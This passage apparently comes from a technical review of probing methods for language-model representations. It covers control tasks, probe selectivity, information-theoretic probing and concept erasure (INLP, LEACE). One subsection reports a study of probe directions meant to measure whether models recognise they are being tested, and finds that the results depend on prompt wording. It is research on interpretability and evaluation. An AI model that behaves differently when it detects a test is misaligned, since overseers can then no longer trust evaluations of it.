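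If researchers shuffle the labels across examples instead of fixing one per word, recognising the word no longer helps a probe predict the label. Jiang shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs, and average control accuracy on the parity task stayed between 0.498 and 0.502 for every layer and type of network. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) also uses a random-label control. Across the first layer of one network, probe selectivity rose by 26.70 points and raw accuracy by 26.71, so subtracting the control barely changed the trend.

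The choice of control also affects what probe selectivity measures, even when the probe and the representation stay the same. For example, Mehrafarin and Konstas compared each probe with two controls, and the two scores measure different aspects of the probe's reliance on position.

### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has learned it. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the representation R and the label T:

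I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. A probe's average loss cannot be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information R contains about T. A better probe gives a tighter bound, and deliberately weakening the probe only makes the estimate worse, so they recommend the most accurate probe available.

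Pimentel and colleagues also argue that BERT's representations contain as much information about a sentence's grammar as the original text does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same representations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar, and reversible processing cannot lose any. For the same reason, any two layers that preserve the whole sentence contain the same amount. Only the ease of extracting the information can differ, and Pimentel and colleagues say they know of almost no attempt to define that precisely.

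They also object to the control task. Its best solution is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language partly means having memorised its words.

Their own experiment shows why ease of extraction matters. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, in 11 languages. In theory, BERT should provide at least as much information about parts of speech, because its representation also identifies the word. Yet their estimate was higher for BERT in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. They attribute the negative differences, which are impossible in theory, to limited training data. Even though they trained 50 probes for each estimate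 and kept the best, they could not extract all the information in the representations.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's question by rewriting the probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p‖q).

The last term measures how far the probe's predictions q are from the true probabilities p. The loss can be low because the representation is informative or because the probe fits well, so the two explanations really are different. If we write the same equation for the control label C and subtract, we get probe selectivity measured in loss instead of accuracy:

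control loss − real loss = [H(C) − H(T)] + [I(T; R) − I(C; R)] + [KL for C − KL for T].

The brackets look like separate contributions from the labels, the representation and the probe. Zhu and Rudzicz simplify the equation by assuming that the control labels are independent of the representation. This suits labels shuffled across examples, but not Hewitt and Liang's control task, where each word has a fixed tag. A representation that identifies the word then also determines its control tag, so I(C; R) equals H(C), and the right-hand side reduces to

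KL for C − KL for T − H(T | R).

H(T | R) is the same for every representation that preserves the whole sentence, so any difference between two such layers must come from the KL terms. These depend on both the probe and the layer, because they measure how well the probe's predictions fit the true probabilities given that layer's representations. The same probe design may memorise easily from layer 1 but poorly from layer 2.

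Zhu and Rudzicz also report that Hewitt and Liang's criterion agrees closely with the one Pimentel and colleagues proposed, and Belinkov repeats this claim. The experimental evidence for this agreement is weak. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call these correlations high because they are similar to those between the accuracy and loss versions of the same criterion. But those were only 0.06 to 0.18, so even switching from accuracy to loss can largely reorder the probes.

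Later work has tried to define ease of extraction. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, who regard the debate as unresolved, list three approaches:

- **V-information** counts only the information that a chosen family of predictors can use. Unlike ordinary information, it can increase through computation, so a layer can offer a linear probe more than the raw sentence does.
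- **Conditional probing** measures what a representation contributes beyond a baseline.
- **A Bayesian account** considers what a learner can extract from limited data, given its prior knowledge.

All three require the researcher to specify something besides the representation, whether a family of predictors, a baseline or a learner. Hewitt and Liang reached a similar view. They compared probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on their materials as well as their skill, rather than to thermometers, as earlier researchers had.

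Low probe selectivity is weak evidence that a representation lacks a property. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained MLP probes on six language models for a task about the colours of objects. In the base version of Llama, the right answer was among the probe's top ten predictions 82.4 per cent of the time, but the control probe scored 88.2 per cent. The control probe also did about as well or better in the other models. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could score well by ranking the common ones high for every object.

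The paper concludes that none of the decoders it tried could recover the task from the input. The control result means that the 82.4 per cent is not evidence that colour is represented, but a less flexible probe might still have positive selectivity on the same layers. On ELMo's first layer, for example, selectivity for dependency edges was −1.0 with the MLP and 6.7 with the bilinear probe.

### The training data as a third factor

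A probe's result can also depend on the examples that define the concept. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* examines attempts to measure, from a language model's activations, whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The usual method takes the average activation on prompts that announce a test and subtracts the average on prompts that describe ordinary use. The score is how well the resulting direction separates new prompts at the layer where it does best. This method trains no classifier, so the probe's capacity to memorise does not affect the score.

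The experiment paired each of six descriptions of a test with each of six descriptions of ordinary use, giving 36 pairs. The task text inside them was identical, and so were the 400 prompts used for scoring. The main comparison covered four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

The wording determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware of being tested. The correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. For one description of a test, changing only the description of ordinary use gave correlations of 0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Two published studies reached opposite conclusions about the trend, and both their results lie within this range.

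The directions also differed between pairs of descriptions. Directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for two directions computed from the same pair on separate halves of the tasks. The reversed trends are stronger evidence than the cosines, because Ying and colleagues found that directions with a cosine near zero can classify the same data almost equally well.

Differences between models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. Much of the rest came from models responding differently to the same wording, so adding test items would hardly help. On a scale where 1 means that differences between models are perfectly repeatable, one pair of descriptions scored 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise this to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

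The figure of 0.8 per cent comes from four models in one family, whose scores averaged over all the wordings differed by at most 0.023. There was little difference to detect, so the figure does not mean that representations hardly matter in general. The pattern was similar in two other families, but the numbers varied, with repeatability between 0.012 and 0.263 across all three families.

The study includes a control comparable to those used to measure probe selectivity, although its scores are not themselves selectivity scores. It randomly reversed the labels in the pairs of prompts that another team had used to build its direction. The resulting meaningless directions scored between 70 and 116 per cent of the published values. One of the four models beat this control by two standard deviations with the first prompt format, but two others did so instead with the second. Subtracting a control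 therefore does not remove the effect of the prompts.

### What erasure selectivity depends on

Erasure selectivity describes what an edit does to concepts other than its target, so it depends on which other concepts the researcher checks. An edit that removes information about a verb's number might leave sentiment intact but damage information about a nearby noun's number. This damage is most clearly due to the representation when the two concepts lie along the same line, because no linear edit can then delete one and keep the other. If the concepts only partly overlap, the damage also depends on the erasure method.

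In the experiment by Canby and colleagues, INLP had about twice the erasure selectivity of AutoAttack in BERT's final layer, for the same target concept and the same other concept. Each method's strength is adjustable, and stronger edits generally did more damage. FGSM and PGD did poorly in the final layer, but in layer 4 they achieved the experiment's best balance of completeness and erasure selectivity.

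The comparison can also depend on the test sentences. Khorasani and colleagues found that FGSM had better erasure selectivity than their method on one set of sentences about the number of reflexive pronouns, although their method was more reliable on most of the other sets.

Erasure selectivity also depends on the probe used to measure the damage. Suppose a representation stores a concept in two coordinates, and an edit aimed at a different concept erases one of them. If a frozen probe reads the surviving coordinate, its output doesn't change and erasure selectivity is 1. If it reads the erased coordinate and its output falls from 99 per cent certainty to 50 per cent, erasure selectivity is 1 − 0.49/0.99, or about 0.51, even though the edit and the representation are the same. A refitted probe could use the surviving coordinate and would show no loss.

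Canby and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the probe by scoring every method with both linear and MLP probes. The choice of probe changed some scores but not the methods' order of reliability in any layer, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single score.

The scoring probe's training data matters for a similar reason. Canby and colleagues removed the correlation between the two nouns' grammatical numbers from that data, because otherwise a probe for the nearby noun's number might partly rely on the subject's number. An edit that removed only the subject's number would then appear to damage the nearby noun's number too.

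### What a change of coordinates leaves unchanged

Suppose an invertible matrix A turns each representation x into Ax. A linear probe can keep every score by changing its weights from w to (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, so it can make the same sets of predictions in either coordinate system. Without a penalty on the weights, the lowest achievable loss is the same in both. If only one set of predictions achieves that loss, fully trained probes will make the same predictions in both systems. This also applies to the control task, since its labels depend on the words and not on the coordinates. The probe's accuracy on each task stays the same, and therefore so does its selectivity.

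Some ways of constraining a probe break this invariance. Weight decay depends on the length of w, and dropout acts on individual coordinates, so both can lead to different predictions after the map. Limiting the rank of the weight matrix preserves the invariance, because multiplying by an invertible matrix leaves rank unchanged. Even without a penalty, the choice of coordinates can affect the probe if training stops early or the classes are perfectly separable, since many boundaries then fit the data equally well.

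The linear probe had no weight penalty or dropout, so if it was close to fully trained, a change of coordinates alone could not explain the 5.4-point gap between ELMo's layers.

INLP starts with the same kind of probe, but then removes the probe's direction w by orthogonal projection, which depends on the coordinates. A formula by Jin and colleagues implies that applying INLP to Ax and converting the result back moves each point along (AᵀA)⁻¹w instead of w. These directions are the same if A is a rotation, but usually differ if A stretches some directions more than others.

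Changing the units alone can alter erasure selectivity. Suppose the probe for the target concept has weights (1, 1), and a frozen logistic probe for another concept uses twice the vertical coordinate as its score. INLP sends the point (1, 1) to the origin, so the other probe's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.50, and the erasure selectivity for that point is 0.57.

Halving the vertical unit doubles every vertical coordinate, and we can adjust both probes so that their scores stay the same. INLP then sends the same point to (−0.6, 0.6) in the original units. The other probe's probability falls only to 0.77, so erasure selectivity is 0.87. The change of unit altered neither the information in the representation nor either probe's predictions before the edit.

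A shear can have a larger effect, because part of the target concept may remain after INLP's first round, and INLP then has to delete another direction. LEACE avoids this problem because erasing the concept and then changing coordinates gives the same result as changing coordinates and then erasing it. Its erasure selectivity stays the same as long as the change of coordinates doesn't affect the scoring probes' predictions either.

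### What each comparison can establish

Both kinds of selectivity depend on the probe and the representation. A comparison can still isolate the effect of one factor if the other factors stay fixed.

| Score | What stays fixed | What varies | What the comparison can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe selectivity | Representation, data and control labels | Probe | Which probe has the larger gap between real and control accuracy on that representation |
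| Probe selectivity | Probe design, data and control labels | Layer or network | Whether that gap depends on the representation, but not which layer represents the property better |
| Probe selectivity | Probe design, representation and real labels | Control labels | Which shortcuts could explain the probe's accuracy |
| Separation score of a probe direction | Models, method and scoring prompts | Prompts that define the concept | Whether a difference between models holds across wordings |
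| Erasure selectivity | Representation, method, target and type of scoring probe | Other concept | Which of the tested concepts the edit disturbs most |
| Erasure selectivity | Representation, concepts and scoring probes | Erasure method | Which method disturbs the tested concepts least, if completeness is similar |
| Erasure selectivity | Representation, concepts and edit | Scoring probe | Whether the measured damage depends on how the probe reads the other concept |
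| Either kind | Information in the representation, data and procedure | Coordinates | Whether the score depends on lengths and angles |
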